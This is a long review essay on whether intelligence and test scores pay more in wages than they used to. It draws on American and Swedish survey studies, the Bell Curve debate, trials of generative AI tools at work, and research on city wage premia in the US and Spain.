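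In the older generation, schooling accounts for nearly all of the return. In the younger one, with family background held constant, one standard deviation of ability was associated with 1.15 more years of school, and each year with 4.9% more income. Schooling therefore accounts for less than 6 of the 30 percentage points. The rest reflects higher incomes among people who scored higher than others with the same schooling.

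Some critics doubt that the AFQT measures intelligence. According to Marks (2022), Claude Fischer and colleagues called it a better measure of social background than of "native" intelligence, and others thought it measured the quality of people's schools. Marks considers these criticisms largely discredited. In his 2023 comparison, test scores and family background correlated at 0.54 in the 1979 Survey, so background could account for about 29% of the variation in scores, but holding background constant lowered the return only slightly, as the table shows. An effect of schooling on the scores is harder to rule out, because some members of the Survey had finished college when they took the test and others were still in high school. Adjusting the scores for age, as Marks did, only partly solves this problem.

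In *Measuring the Effects of Cognitive Ability* (1996), Cawley, Conneely and colleagues analysed the same military tests and found that the wage return to *g* differs by race and sex. A single return for the whole country is therefore an average that can change when the mix of workers changes, for instance when more women take paid jobs.

### *The Bell Curve* and the classes of 1972 and 1980

Herrnstein and Murray made the best-known case for a rising return to intelligence in *The Bell Curve* (1994). They argued that two changes around the middle of the century tied success more closely to intelligence. Universities opened to bright students from all backgrounds, and the economy created many new jobs that required a good deal of reasoning. They wrote that the growing link between ability and success "seems beyond dispute", and they expected American society to divide increasingly by intelligence.

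Intelligence may pay more in a society that selects people for it, even if work does not become more complex. Colleges admit students partly on the basis of tests that correlate strongly with IQ tests. Strenze (2015) explains in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* that this would link IQ to education even if college work required no unusual intelligence. Some employers also test applicants. In 2000, Charles Tittle and Thomas Rotolo found that IQ was more closely related to income in American states where more employers used standardised tests. Their data had several problems, but the result supports the idea that selection can raise the rewards for intelligence.

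Murnane, Willett and Levy (1995), in *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination*, provided some of the strongest evidence that the return to cognitive skills was rising. They used national surveys of students in their last year of high school in 1972 and 1980, and compared the two groups' wages six years later, at about age 24. Basic cognitive skills, measured in high school, had a larger effect on wages in 1986 than in 1978. This was true of both men and women, whether or not they had gone to college. For women, the higher return to these skills accounted for all of the increase in the wage premium for education after high school.

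Comparing people of the same age at two dates avoids mistaking ageing for historical change, but the age chosen affects the result. Murnane and colleagues found that skills had a much smaller effect on wages two years after high school than six years after.

In one study that Marks reviews, people whose mathematical ability was one standard deviation higher earned 2% more in 1978. By 1987, the difference was 5% for men and 7.5% for women. Marks also reports that a later comparison of surveys of the two generations found the opposite trend for men, with a larger percentage difference in wages in the older survey.

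Marks's own estimates rise far more, from 8% for people who were 29 in the early 1970s to 34% for those who reached that age around 1990. But the correlation between ability and log income only slightly more than doubled, from 0.14 to 0.31. The rest of the fourfold increase in the slope came from the spread of log incomes, which, judging by Marks's coefficients, was nearly twice as large in the younger generation. Because he used yearly income, part of that spread reflects how many weeks people worked rather than how well their work paid.

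The early figure may also be too low. Only 22.6% of the Project Talent students answered the follow-up at age 29. If those who were doing badly were less likely to answer, the survey would miss many low incomes and understate the income gap between people with high and low scores. Marks weighted the answers, which can correct for known differences between those who replied and those who didn't, but perhaps not for this one. The return probably rose between these generations, though by much less than a factor of four.

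Herrnstein and Murray's explanation, that able people were increasingly sorted into colleges and demanding jobs, doesn't fit this rise very well. Such sorting should have made ability a better predictor of education and occupation, but it predicted both about as well in the older generation as in the younger, even though it went with more income in the younger. One standard deviation of ability went with about 1.5 more years of schooling in both generations, and the correlation between ability and occupational status was 0.44 in the older one and 0.46 in the younger.

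### A rise among able graduates

Able people get more schooling, so a regression without test scores overstates the return to schooling by including part of the return to ability. In the 1979 Survey, each extra year of school was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more ability. If the return to ability is 10% per standard deviation, the regression overstates the return to a year of school by 2.5 percentage points. If the return to ability then doubles, the estimated return to schooling rises by another 2.5 points, even though the true return hasn't changed.

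In *Omitted Ability Bias and the Increase in the Return to Schooling*, Blackburn and Neumark tested whether growing bias from leaving ability out of wage estimates explained the sharp rise in the return to schooling in the 1980s. They concluded that it did not, and found that the return had risen largely among workers of relatively high academic ability.

This is narrower than a general rise in the return to ability. If the college premium goes up by ten percentage points among people of high ability and stays the same among everyone else, ability pays ten points more among college graduates but no more than before among people who didn't go to college. For women at least, this is hard to reconcile with Murnane and colleagues, who attributed the whole increase in the schooling premium to a higher return to skills and found that skills had come to matter more for people without college too.

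The studies can disagree because they separate ageing from historical change in different ways. Blackburn and Neumark followed one generation as it grew older. Researchers who follow people born in 1960 see them at age 20 in 1980 and at age 30 in 1990, but never at age 30 in 1980. If ability raises these people's wages more in 1990 than in 1980, the economy may have changed, or ability may matter more at 30 than at 20.

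Age strongly affects the correlation between intelligence and income. Strenze combined many studies and found that it was only 0.01 at ages 20 to 24, but 0.20 at 25 to 29 and 0.27 at 30 to 34. Many able people in their early twenties are still studying or have just started work, while their less able classmates have several years of experience. A researcher who followed one generation through the 1980s would therefore have seen the return to ability rise even if the economy had not changed.

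The 1979 Survey allows somewhat better comparisons over time than a study of a single birth year, because its members were born over about eight years. Researchers can compare 24-year-olds in 1981 with 24-year-olds in 1988. But when they also divide people by schooling and ability, some groups have few or no members, as the economist James Heckman, one of Cawley's co-authors, showed with several colleagues. Among 1,621 white men aged 30, only 2.2% of the bottom quarter by ability, about nine men, had exactly four years of college, and none had more. In the top quarter, 57% had at least four years of college, and nobody had left school before the twelfth grade.

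It is therefore almost impossible to learn from these data what a degree would earn a man of low ability, or how much a very able man would lose by dropping out of high school. Most researchers fill the gaps by assuming that the effects of age and time are linear. Heckman and his colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it. Without it, they found that the wage gap between college and high-school graduates had clearly widened in the mid-1980s only for young white men in the top quarter of ability. This agrees with Blackburn and Neumark, but the group is small, and for most other groups there were too few data to tell whether the gap had widened.

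### Studies from 1929 to 2003

Studying many generations makes it easier to distinguish the effects of ageing from those of historical change. Strenze's meta-analysis, first published in 2007, statistically combined earlier studies in which researchers measured intelligence at least three years before success. The table gives the average correlations between intelligence and success by the date when success was measured, corrected for measurement error.

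| Period | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1959 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1960–1969 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 1970–1979 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1980–1989 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 1990–2003 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The links between intelligence and both education and occupation hardly changed. The link with income was weaker in the 1970s and 1980s, but some of the large surveys from those decades followed people only into their twenties, when intelligence is only weakly related to income. In the survey of the high-school class of 1972, for example, the correlation was 0.04.

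Strenze then ran a regression that adjusted for people's ages when they were tested and when their success was measured. The correlation with education rose slightly over the years, the correlation with occupation fell clearly, and the correlation with income had no reliable trend. He concluded that the overall link between intelligence and success had not consistently risen or fallen. These results are strong evidence against the prediction in *The Bell Curve* that all three correlations would rise.

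Samuel Bowles, Herbert Gintis and Melissa Osborne reached a similar conclusion in 2001 using a quite different method, which is reassuring. In 65 estimates from 24 studies, they found that one standard deviation of ability was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more income, with no trend between 1960 and 1995. Strenze criticised them for counting some samples more than once and for mixing studies that tested people before their careers began with studies that tested them afterwards. The 2001 estimates also controlled for other variables, often including schooling, so they are closer to *b*′ than to *b*.

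Neither survey covers the shift from farming to factory and office work, the change that matters most for the historical claim. Strenze included only Western societies, and 36 of his 49 intelligence datasets came from the United States. His earliest period, which ends in 1959, has only three samples with income data. By then most Americans already lived in towns. If the return to ability rose during that shift, most of the rise could have happened before these studies began.

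Strenze's steady correlations are also compatible with a rising wage return to intelligence, because the return grows with the spread of log incomes. If the correlation stays at 0.20 while the standard deviation of log incomes grows from 0.50 to 0.65, the return to one standard deviation of intelligence rises from 10% to 13%. Wage inequality in the United States widened in the 1980s, so Murnane and colleagues could be right that skills came to pay more, even if intelligence predicted a person's place in the income ranking no better than it had in 1960.

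Whether such a rise supports the historical claim depends on why pay gaps widened. The claim gains some support if new technology made skilled work more valuable, as in the model of Nelson and Phelps. But if unions lost members and the minimum wage fell behind prices, low-paid workers would have fallen further behind even if work had not become more complex. Because these workers have lower test scores on average, the measured return to ability would have risen too. The rise didn't last. Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, found that cognitive skills had a 30 to 50% larger effect on wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s.

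## Wages and test scores since 2000

Castex and Dechter compared the hourly wages of two generations of Americans aged 18 to 28 who had left school. The older generation comes from the 1979 Survey, and the younger one from a second survey, which began in 1997 with 8,984 people aged 12 to 16. Both generations took the same set of military tests. The wages are from 1980 to 1991 for the older generation and from 1999 to 2008 for the younger one.

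Among men with the same education and work experience, an AFQT score one standard deviation higher went with wages that were 9.6% higher in the older generation and 3.3% higher in the younger. For women, the figure fell from 10.8% to 6.2%. The effect for men in the 1980s was nearly three times as large as for the younger generation, so the abstract's figure of 30 to 50% considerably understates the change in the paper's main results.

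The wage premium for education grew over the same period. Among men with the same test score, those with a bachelor's degree earned about 47% more than high-school dropouts in the older generation and about 73% more in the younger.

A change in the tests could have produced a false fall. The older generation took them on paper and the younger one on a computer, mostly at younger ages. If the younger generation's scores were noisier, they would predict wages less well even if employers valued ability as much as before. Castex and Dechter looked for this in several ways:

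- They compared only people who took the tests at 16. The return still fell, from 8.9% to 3.2% for men and from 13.0% to 4.5% for women.
- For people who had also taken the SAT, a college admissions test, they used the SAT score to correct for noise in the AFQT score. This raised the estimated returns in both generations, but the return still fell by more than half.
- They checked whether the younger generation had tried less hard, since the surveyors paid them less for taking the tests. One standard deviation went with 4.6% higher wages among young men who gave reasons such as curiosity about the test, and 1.6% among those who did it for the money or had nothing better to do. Lack of effort does seem to make scores less informative, but even the motivated men had less than half the return of the older generation.

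Adjusting for changes in age, family background, occupations and industries made little difference. The return also fell at every level of education, and among men with bachelor's degrees it dropped from 15.9% to 4.0%.

### Why the return stopped growing with experience

Young men in the two generations started work with almost the same return to ability, about 2.5% per standard deviation. The return then grew by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of experience in the older generation, and by less than 0.1 points in the younger one. This puts the return after ten years at about 10.6% for the older generation and 3.2% for the younger.

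Castex and Dechter suggest that technology changed more slowly in the 2000s, so workers had less to learn on the job and quick learners had fewer chances to pull ahead. This is the mechanism that Nelson and Phelps proposed. Castex and Dechter measured the pace of change by the fall in the price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods, with some adjustment for quality. By this measure, technology improved by an average of 5 to 7% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, but only about 1% a year in the 2000s. Businesses also kept their equipment longer, which fits this account because machines go out of date less quickly when technology changes slowly.

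If this explanation is right, the fall is evidence that change, rather than complexity, makes intelligence pay, because American society surely didn't become simpler between 1985 and 2005.

Castex and Dechter also consider another explanation. Employers can't see a new worker's ability directly, so they judge by education at first and adjust pay as they learn more. If degrees became a better guide to ability, employers in the 2000s would have known more from the start and had less to learn later. Ability could then be worth as much as before, with more of the reward coming through the degree.

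Two of their results count against this, at least for men. If employers had started to learn much more from education, a year of school should have raised starting wages by more in the younger generation. The estimates are 10.2% for the older men and 9.1% for the younger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation between men's test scores and years of schooling also barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.53. Years of schooling don't measure grades or the quality of a college, though, and employers may have learned more from those.

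### The part of the return that comes through school

Castex and Dechter compared people with the same education, so their figures leave out the wages that able people gain by getting more education. *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts* (Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa, 2024) estimates the return both with and without holding schooling constant, for white Americans aged 25 to 39 in the same two surveys. The table converts these estimates to the return per standard deviation of the older generation's scores.

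| Wage gain per standard deviation | Older generation | Younger generation |
|---|---|---|
| White men, total | 19.6% | 13.5% |
| White men with the same schooling | 11.7% | 4.7% |
| White men, through schooling | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| White women, total | 21.6% | 20.5% |
| White women with the same schooling | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| White women, through schooling | 10.2% | 12.3% |

The total return to ability fell by almost a third for white men. For white women, a larger gain through schooling made up for most of the loss elsewhere, so the total fell by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. The total is the better measure for the historical claim, and it fell much less than Castex and Dechter's figures suggest, perhaps not at all for white women.

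### A changed distribution of scores

Hellerstein and colleagues also argue that the fall for white men depends on a change in the scores themselves. The median score hardly changed between the generations, but the lowest scorers fell further behind. The 5th percentile for white men dropped from 118 to 113 on the test's scale, and the 1st percentile from 104 to 94.

This matters because a regression fits one straight line to a relation that may be curved. The slope of that line is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring scores. The weight on the step from one score to the next is

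weight = (share below × share above × gap between their average scores × size of the step) / variance of scores

Suppose test scores can only be −1, 0 or 1. Moving from −1 to 0 raises wages by 3%, and moving from 0 to 1 raises them by 12%. These increases are the same in both generations, but the younger generation has more low scorers.

| | Share at −1 | Share at 0 | Share at 1 | Weight on lower step | Weight on upper step | Estimated return |
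|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 9% |
| Younger generation | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7.5% |

In the older generation, for example, 10% of people score below the lower step and 90% score at or above its top. The two groups' average scores differ by 1.33 and the variance of scores is 0.36, so the weight is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.33 / 0.36, or a third. The estimated return falls from 9% in the older generation to 7.5% in the younger, although employers pay both generations the same for each score.

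Hellerstein and colleagues applied the older generation's weights to the younger generation's wages. With this adjustment, each additional test point was associated with 0.69% higher wages for white men in the younger generation, compared with 0.46% without it and 0.68% in the older generation. For white women, the adjustment increased the decline in this wage difference between generations from 5% to about 15%.

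Among the older men, wages rose with scores at a fairly steady rate. Among the younger men, wages hardly rose between about the 5th and 20th percentiles, and they were flat again near the median. Giving less weight to low scores makes the fall disappear because it gives less weight to the range where wages stopped rising with ability. The disappearance therefore doesn't show that employers paid young men the same for each score, as in the example.

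The comparison depends heavily on the choice of weights. If the relation between scores and wages is close to a straight line, as it was for the older men, any set of weights gives nearly the same slope. Applying the younger generation's weights to the older men should therefore leave their return near 0.68%, and nearly all of the fall to 0.46% would remain. Hellerstein and colleagues have shown that the return fell among men with low and middling scores, but I don't think they have shown that the overall return stayed the same.

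The flat stretch at low scores could also come from noise, if some of the young men with low scores didn't try. Hellerstein and colleagues doubt this explanation because the distribution of women's scores changed in much the same way, yet women's estimated return hardly fell. They also found that maths scores in two other national surveys had become more skewed towards the bottom. But those surveys didn't show the growing group of very low scorers that appears in the military tests, so they only partly support the finding.

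### Evidence from wages alone

A test taken at 15 may be a poor measure of someone's skill at 28. Lochner, Park and Shin (2025), in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.*, point out that comparing two generations' teenage scores also reflects any change in how skills develop after the test. For example, the younger generation got nearly three times as much of its early work experience in sales jobs.

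They avoided tests altogether by following the same men's wages for many years. They first removed the differences in pay that go with education, experience and race. What remains for each man in each year is

unexplained log wage = *μ* × skill + luck

where *μ* is the return to unobserved skill that year. Luck, such as a good bonus or a short illness, mostly fades within about six years, but skill lasts. Suppose a group of men earned 30% more than otherwise similar men in 1980. If they were still 15% ahead in 1987 but only 12% ahead in 1993, and their lead in skill hadn't changed, then *μ* fell by about a fifth between 1987 and 1993.

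Lochner and colleagues used survey data on 3,766 American men from 1970 to 2012 and found that the return was fairly stable until the mid-1980s. It then fell by roughly half, mostly in the late 1980s and 1990s. Tax records also showed a large decline.

Unexplained differences in wages grew over the same decades, and economists had often taken this growth as a sign that skill was paying more. Lochner and colleagues conclude instead that workers' skills became more unequal. If the return to skill halves while the spread of skill more than doubles, wages become more unequal even though each unit of skill adds less to them.

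Their method assumes that skilled men keep their lead in ability. If the most skilled men's abilities had faded faster than other men's, the wage gap between them would have narrowed even if the return to skill had stayed constant. When they tested this assumption with repeated memory tests of men aged 50 to 70, they found that those who started ahead kept nearly all of their lead. This is weak support, because memory scores correlate at only 0.07 with the unexplained wage differences.

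Unobserved skill is also much broader than intelligence, since it includes persistence, charm, knowledge of a trade and any other lasting quality that employers pay for. Still, a method without test scores gives a fall about as large as the one in Castex and Dechter.

The timing is a problem for the idea that slower technological change caused the fall. Castex and Dechter date the slowdown to the late 1990s, but Lochner and colleagues found that the return had been falling since the late 1980s. Comparing two generations can't settle when the fall began, because it leaves a gap in the 1990s between the two periods. Some economists date the slowdown in demand for skilled workers to the late 1980s, which would fit Lochner and colleagues' finding better. Catherine Weinberger, however, compared Americans seven years after they finished high school in 1972 and 1992, and concluded that maths scores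 had a larger effect on earnings in the later group. That could be true even if the return fell during the 1990s, provided it had risen by more before then.

### Swedish conscripts

Sweden has much better data for following the return year by year, because the army tested nearly every young man. At 18 or 19, conscripts took a cognitive test covering reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each conscript for about 25 minutes and scored traits such as perseverance, emotional stability and the ability to work in a group.

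Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, linked these scores to the wages of men aged 38 to 42 in each year from 1992 to 2013. They compared men of the same age and included both scores in the same regression, so each return is the wage gain from one kind of skill among men with the same score on the other. They didn't hold education constant.

In private companies, the return to one standard deviation of noncognitive skill rose from about 7% to 14%, mostly in the second half of the 1990s. The return to cognitive skill rose less in those years and then fell somewhat after 2000. Over the whole period and across all kinds of work, the return to cognitive skill averaged about 11%, slightly more than the average return to noncognitive skill.

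The interview and intelligence scores correlate at about 0.35, so without the interview score, the return to intelligence would have seemed to rise by about 2.5 percentage points when employers were actually paying more for noncognitive skill. American studies that lack a good measure of noncognitive skill may contain the same error.

The scores are noisy, partly because a short interview is an imprecise way to judge someone's character. Edin and colleagues corrected for this using other researchers' estimates of the noise in each score. They also tried a method that used the scores of the conscripts' brothers and allowed the noise to change over time, and found much the same trends.

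The return to noncognitive skill rose most among roughly the best-paid tenth of workers. Cognitive skill came to matter more around the middle of the wage distribution. The gap between high and low wages grew from 1995 to 2010, and Edin and colleagues attribute about 43% of that growth to the rising return to noncognitive skill. They find that changes in the return to cognitive skill slightly reduced the gap.

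These results make it hard to argue that the modern economy rewards intelligence more and more. Swedish companies were adopting computers and moving production abroad, and Edin and colleagues found that both trends raised the return to noncognitive skill relative to cognitive skill. But the return to cognitive skill remained high, so the Swedish results after 1992 are consistent with the view that cities and markets reward reasoning more than medieval farms did.

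### More pay for working well with others

David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) offers an explanation for the American and Swedish trends. When people divide up work, each person can do what they are best at, but they have to agree on who does what and combine the results. Social skills make this coordination easier. For example, a programmer who works easily with a designer can hand over the parts she does badly instead of doing everything herself.

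Deming estimated that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of American employment between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. He compared the same two generations as Castex and Dechter and found that the return to test scores fell while the return to social skills rose.

His evidence on wages is weaker than the Swedish evidence, because the two American surveys asked different questions, while the Swedish psychologists used the same interview procedure throughout. The older American generation rated how sociable they were, and the younger one answered two questions about extraversion. Lochner and colleagues note that the extraversion questions may be a better measure of the same trait. The return would then seem to rise even if employers valued social skills no more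 than before.

If Deming is right, a complex economy might increase the rewards for getting along with people more than the rewards for reasoning. A medieval farmer dealt mostly with relatives and neighbours he had known all his life, while an engineer in a large company may have to persuade strangers in several departments.

### Falling demand for cognitive work

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that American demand for highly skilled workers began to fall around 2000. They think demand fell because companies had finished much of the work of adopting computers. Keeping computer systems running takes less skilled labour than designing them and reorganising a business around them.

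Suppose companies want 1,000 computer systems and install 100 a year for ten years. If each system lasts twenty years, they need only about 50 replacements a year in the long run. Half the people who installed the systems then have to find other work, even though companies use more computers than ever.

On this account, many college graduates took jobs they would once have considered beneath them, pushing less educated workers further down or out of work, so graduates could still earn much more than other workers. If employers filled even routine jobs with graduates, this might also help explain why degrees kept their value when test scores did not, though that is speculation.

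Both this account and the one based on Nelson and Phelps imply that new technology rewards able people most while others are still adopting it. For Nelson and Phelps, anyone who learns the new methods quickly benefits, including a farmer or a shopkeeper, whereas Beaudry and colleagues see the benefit going mainly to people whose job is to build and organise the new systems.

An overall cognitive score can also hide changes in how much particular mental skills pay. In *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills* (2022), Santiago Hermo and colleagues used the Swedish conscripts' separate scores for logical reasoning and vocabulary, and found that reasoning came to pay more relative to vocabulary. Average reasoning scores rose across generations while vocabulary scores fell. Using a model, they estimate that over a third of the rise in reasoning scores was due to the change in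 what employers paid for.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that one standard deviation of reasoning once raised pay by 6% and one of vocabulary by 4%, and that the figures are now 7% and 3%. Someone one standard deviation higher in both still earns about 10% more, so the return to the combined score hasn't changed. But the return to reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, has risen, and reasoning is closer to what most people mean by intelligence. This makes the flat Swedish trend somewhat weaker evidence against the claim that intelligence pays more now than it used to.

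### Does generative AI help the weak or the strong?

Generative AI could change the return to human ability again. If a chatbot writes a decent report for anyone who asks, poor writers will gain much more than good ones. But if it mixes good advice with bad, people who can tell the difference will gain more.

Early trials of AI tools mostly found that weaker workers gained more than stronger ones. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished about 40% faster and wrote better reports, and the gap in quality between the best and worst writers shrank.

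Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. They reported in a 2023 working paper that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by about a third among new and less skilled agents. The most experienced and skilled agents gained very little.

The assistant had learned from past conversations, in which the best agents' habits were especially valuable, and it suggested similar replies to everyone else. Knowing how to calm an angry customer had set the best agents apart. Now a new agent could do something similar by following the suggestions, so part of the benefit of that skill went to other agents too.

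Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested how using AI affected the work of 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who had scored below average in an earlier exercise improved by 43%, while those above average improved by 17%. The researchers also set a business problem designed so that the AI would tend to give a wrong answer. Consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve this problem correctly than those who worked without it.

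Nicholas Otis and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI business adviser. The adviser had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while the results of those who had been doing badly fell by 8 to 10%. Antonio Roldán-Monés (2024) also found that more able students benefited more from access to AI in a university debating competition.

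The need for judgement could explain why the Kenyan results differ from those for support agents. Suppose the adviser offers ten ideas, five that would each raise profits by 4% and five that would each lower them by 4%. An owner who picks four good ideas and one bad one gains about 12%, while an owner who picks two good ones and three bad ones loses about 4%. Support agents need less judgement because most of the suggested replies are usable and customers quickly object to bad ones.

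One widely reported study no longer counts as evidence, because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student there, had claimed in 2024 that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a materials company while doing little for the weakest.

None of the main trials measures the return to intelligence directly. They group people by experience or by past performance on similar work. A new support agent may be more intelligent than one with five years in the job, so a tool that helps beginners catch up lowers the return to experience but may not change the return to intelligence. It could even raise the return to intelligence, if intelligent beginners no longer need years of practice to outperform less intelligent colleagues with more experience.

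AI may also affect how people learn, and Nelson and Phelps attributed much of able workers' advantage to learning. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which 52 programmers, mostly junior, learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, and averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without one. Those who asked the assistant to explain things instead of just writing the code tended to learn more. If quick learners are also more likely to use AI this way, AI could widen the gap between them and others over time, even if it narrows the gap on any single task. The experiment was small and covered only one short session, so its results are only suggestive.

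Smaller gaps in output needn't mean smaller gaps in pay, either. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official pay records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation, though many of the workers were using them by 2024. Employers may take longer than two years to adjust pay. Most of the trials also tested AI tools from 2024 or earlier, which mainly gave advice or wrote drafts. Tools that finish whole projects could have quite different effects, because they may leave workers only to check the results, which takes different abilities from doing the work.

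## Cities, countryside and countries compared today

Comparing two places in the same year, using the same test and kind of wage record, avoids most of the problems of comparing Americans in the 1980s with Americans in the 2000s. But people choose where to live. If able people move to cities, city wages will be higher even if working in a city doesn't raise anyone's pay.

In *Cities and Skills* (2001), Glaeser and Maré found that American workers in cities earned 33% more than workers elsewhere. City workers had an advantage long before computers or modern universities. In 1899, Adna Weber put the wage gap in nineteenth-century Germany at over 50%.

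Much of this money goes on higher rent and other local living costs. When Glaeser and Maré adjusted wages for the cost of living, workers in larger metropolitan areas no longer earned more than those in smaller ones. But employers still pay the higher wages, which suggests that people produce more in big cities. Otherwise a firm that sells to the whole country could save money by moving to a place with lower wages.

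High prices needn't change the return to ability. If everything costs 20% more in the city, all workers lose the same share of their purchasing power, so the proportional gap between more and less able workers stays the same. But rent takes a larger share of low incomes, so expensive housing probably widens the gap in living standards a little.

### Following people who move

Differences in intelligence, at least as the AFQT measures it, don't explain why wages are higher in cities. Among the Americans in the 1979 Survey, scores were higher in smaller metropolitan areas than in those with a big city. Adding the scores to the regression hardly changed the big-city wage premium, which stayed near 25%.

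Ambition or good health might. Researchers can allow for these traits by following the same people from place to place:

log wage = city effect + worker effect + other factors

The worker effect covers every lasting quality that raises a person's pay wherever they work. We can estimate the city effect only from people who move between cities, because if someone never leaves Madrid, we can't separate what Madrid adds to their wage from what they would earn anywhere.

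After Glaeser and Maré controlled for fixed differences between workers, their estimate of the big-city wage premium fell to 10.9% in one survey and 4.5% in another. The drop could mean that most of the original premium came from more productive workers living in big cities. But people may also learn more in cities and keep the benefit when they leave, in which case the method gives misleading answers.

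Suppose a city raises pay by 9% on arrival and by another 3% for each year of work there, because people learn faster. A man who moves in and stays five years earns on average 18% more during that time than he did before. A second man starts his career in the city and leaves after five years. He also earns on average 18% more while he is there than he would have earned elsewhere, but he loses only the 9% when he leaves, so he stays 15% ahead. A researcher who assumes that the city affects pay only while people work in it would estimate the effect at 18% from the first man's wages and at 3% from the second man's, the difference between 18% and 15%.

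Before moving to a metropolitan area, young American workers earned 2 to 4% less than those who stayed outside one, and afterwards they earned 8 to 12% more. Those who moved out of a metropolitan area lost only 1 to 5%. In a survey of older men, the gains from moving in came more slowly, and those who left again lost nothing. The small losses suggest that people keep what they learned in the city, but they may also be small because people mostly leave when they have found an unusually good job elsewhere.

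### Madrid and Santiago

De la Roca and Puga (2017), in *Learning by Working in Big Cities*, had much better data. They used monthly Spanish records on 157,113 men, with earnings from 2004 to 2009 and job histories going back as far as 1980. They could therefore estimate separately how much a year of experience in a big city and a year in a small one added to later pay.

A first year of work in Madrid or Barcelona raised earnings by 3.1% more than a first year in a city outside the largest five. A man who started work in Madrid earned 9% more than an otherwise identical man in Santiago de Compostela, a city of median size, and after ten years he earned 36% more. If he moved to Santiago after five years, he lost about the initial 9%, but he still earned 14.5% more than the man who had always worked there, because his experience in Madrid was more valuable.

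Spanish men moved into the five largest cities about as often as they moved out, so the two errors in the example above nearly cancelled. A study that ignored learning would therefore have estimated the immediate gain quite accurately, but it would have left out the gain from learning, which is about as large.

Men in Madrid earned 46% more on average than men in Santiago. The table splits this gap into three parts, using the sample's average of 7.7 years worked in one city.

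| | Proportional gain | Average earnings, with Santiago at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in Santiago | | 100 |
| Sorting | 11% | 111 |
| Immediate gain from working in Madrid | 9% | 122 |
| Learning over 7.7 years | 20% | 146 |

Multiplied together, the three gains (1.11 × 1.09 × 1.20) come to about 1.46, allowing for rounding. Learning makes up about half of the gap, and sorting a little over a quarter. The 11% for sorting is what remains after the other two steps, so it also includes differences in hours and anything else the estimates leave out.

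Most of the sorting seems to be by occupation. Jobs that require at least a bachelor's or engineering degree made up 10.9% of employment in Madrid and Barcelona, compared with 3.5% in cities outside the top five. After allowing for the effect of big-city experience, De la Roca and Puga found almost no difference in ability between men in big and small cities within the same broad occupational group.

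### How much more ability pays in a big city

A wage premium that everyone receives raises the level, *a*, but not the return to ability, *b*. De la Roca and Puga tested whether *b* is higher in cities by comparing men at the 75th and 25th percentiles of ability. After ten years, the abler man earned 39% more in Madrid than he would have in Santiago, and the less able man earned 33% more.

In a bell-shaped distribution, these two men are about 1.35 standard deviations apart. The return to one standard deviation of ability is therefore about 3 percentage points higher in Madrid after ten years. A return of 10% in Santiago would be between 13 and 14% in Madrid.

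This supports the idea that abler people gain more from cities, but the effect is modest. De la Roca and Puga had no test scores, so they measured "ability" by the worker effect from the wage equation. They showed that men who would earn more anywhere also gain a larger percentage from big-city experience, but these men may be unusually persistent or charming as well as clever. The percentage gain from big-city experience was about the same for every group when they grouped men by education or occupation instead.

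American evidence differs on schooling. Nathaniel Baum-Snow and Ronni Pavan found that the big-city wage premium comes more from faster wage growth with experience among college graduates, and more from higher wages from the start among high-school graduates. If this growth comes from learning on the job, college graduates learn more from working in a big city than high-school graduates do.

Bacolod, Blum and Strange (2006), in *Skills in the City*, tested whether pay for particular skills rose with a city's population. They used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, in which the American government described what thousands of jobs require, from calculus to finger dexterity, and assumed that workers in the 1990 census had the skills their occupations required.

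Cognitive skills paid more in larger cities. In an occupation with average cognitive demands, such as cashier, the pay of a high-school graduate rose by about 0.056% for each 1% increase in population. In an occupation one standard deviation more demanding, it rose by about 0.068%. Over a tenfold difference in population, these figures give increases of 14% and 17%. One standard deviation of cognitive skill therefore pays almost 3% more in a city of three million than in one of 300,000. This is close to the Spanish result, which is reassuring because the two studies define ability so differently.

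People skills also pay more in large cities. Over the same tenfold difference in city size, a graduate's pay rises by about 12% in jobs that involve little more than giving and receiving instructions, and by about 20% in jobs that require dealing with people more fully. This fits Deming's account of why social skills have become more valuable. Motor skills and physical strength pay less in larger cities.

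The extra reward for cognitive skill was largest in occupations somewhat below the top. For legal assistants, for example, it was about twice as large as for lawyers. If it arose mainly because the best people can serve bigger markets, it should have been largest in the top occupations.

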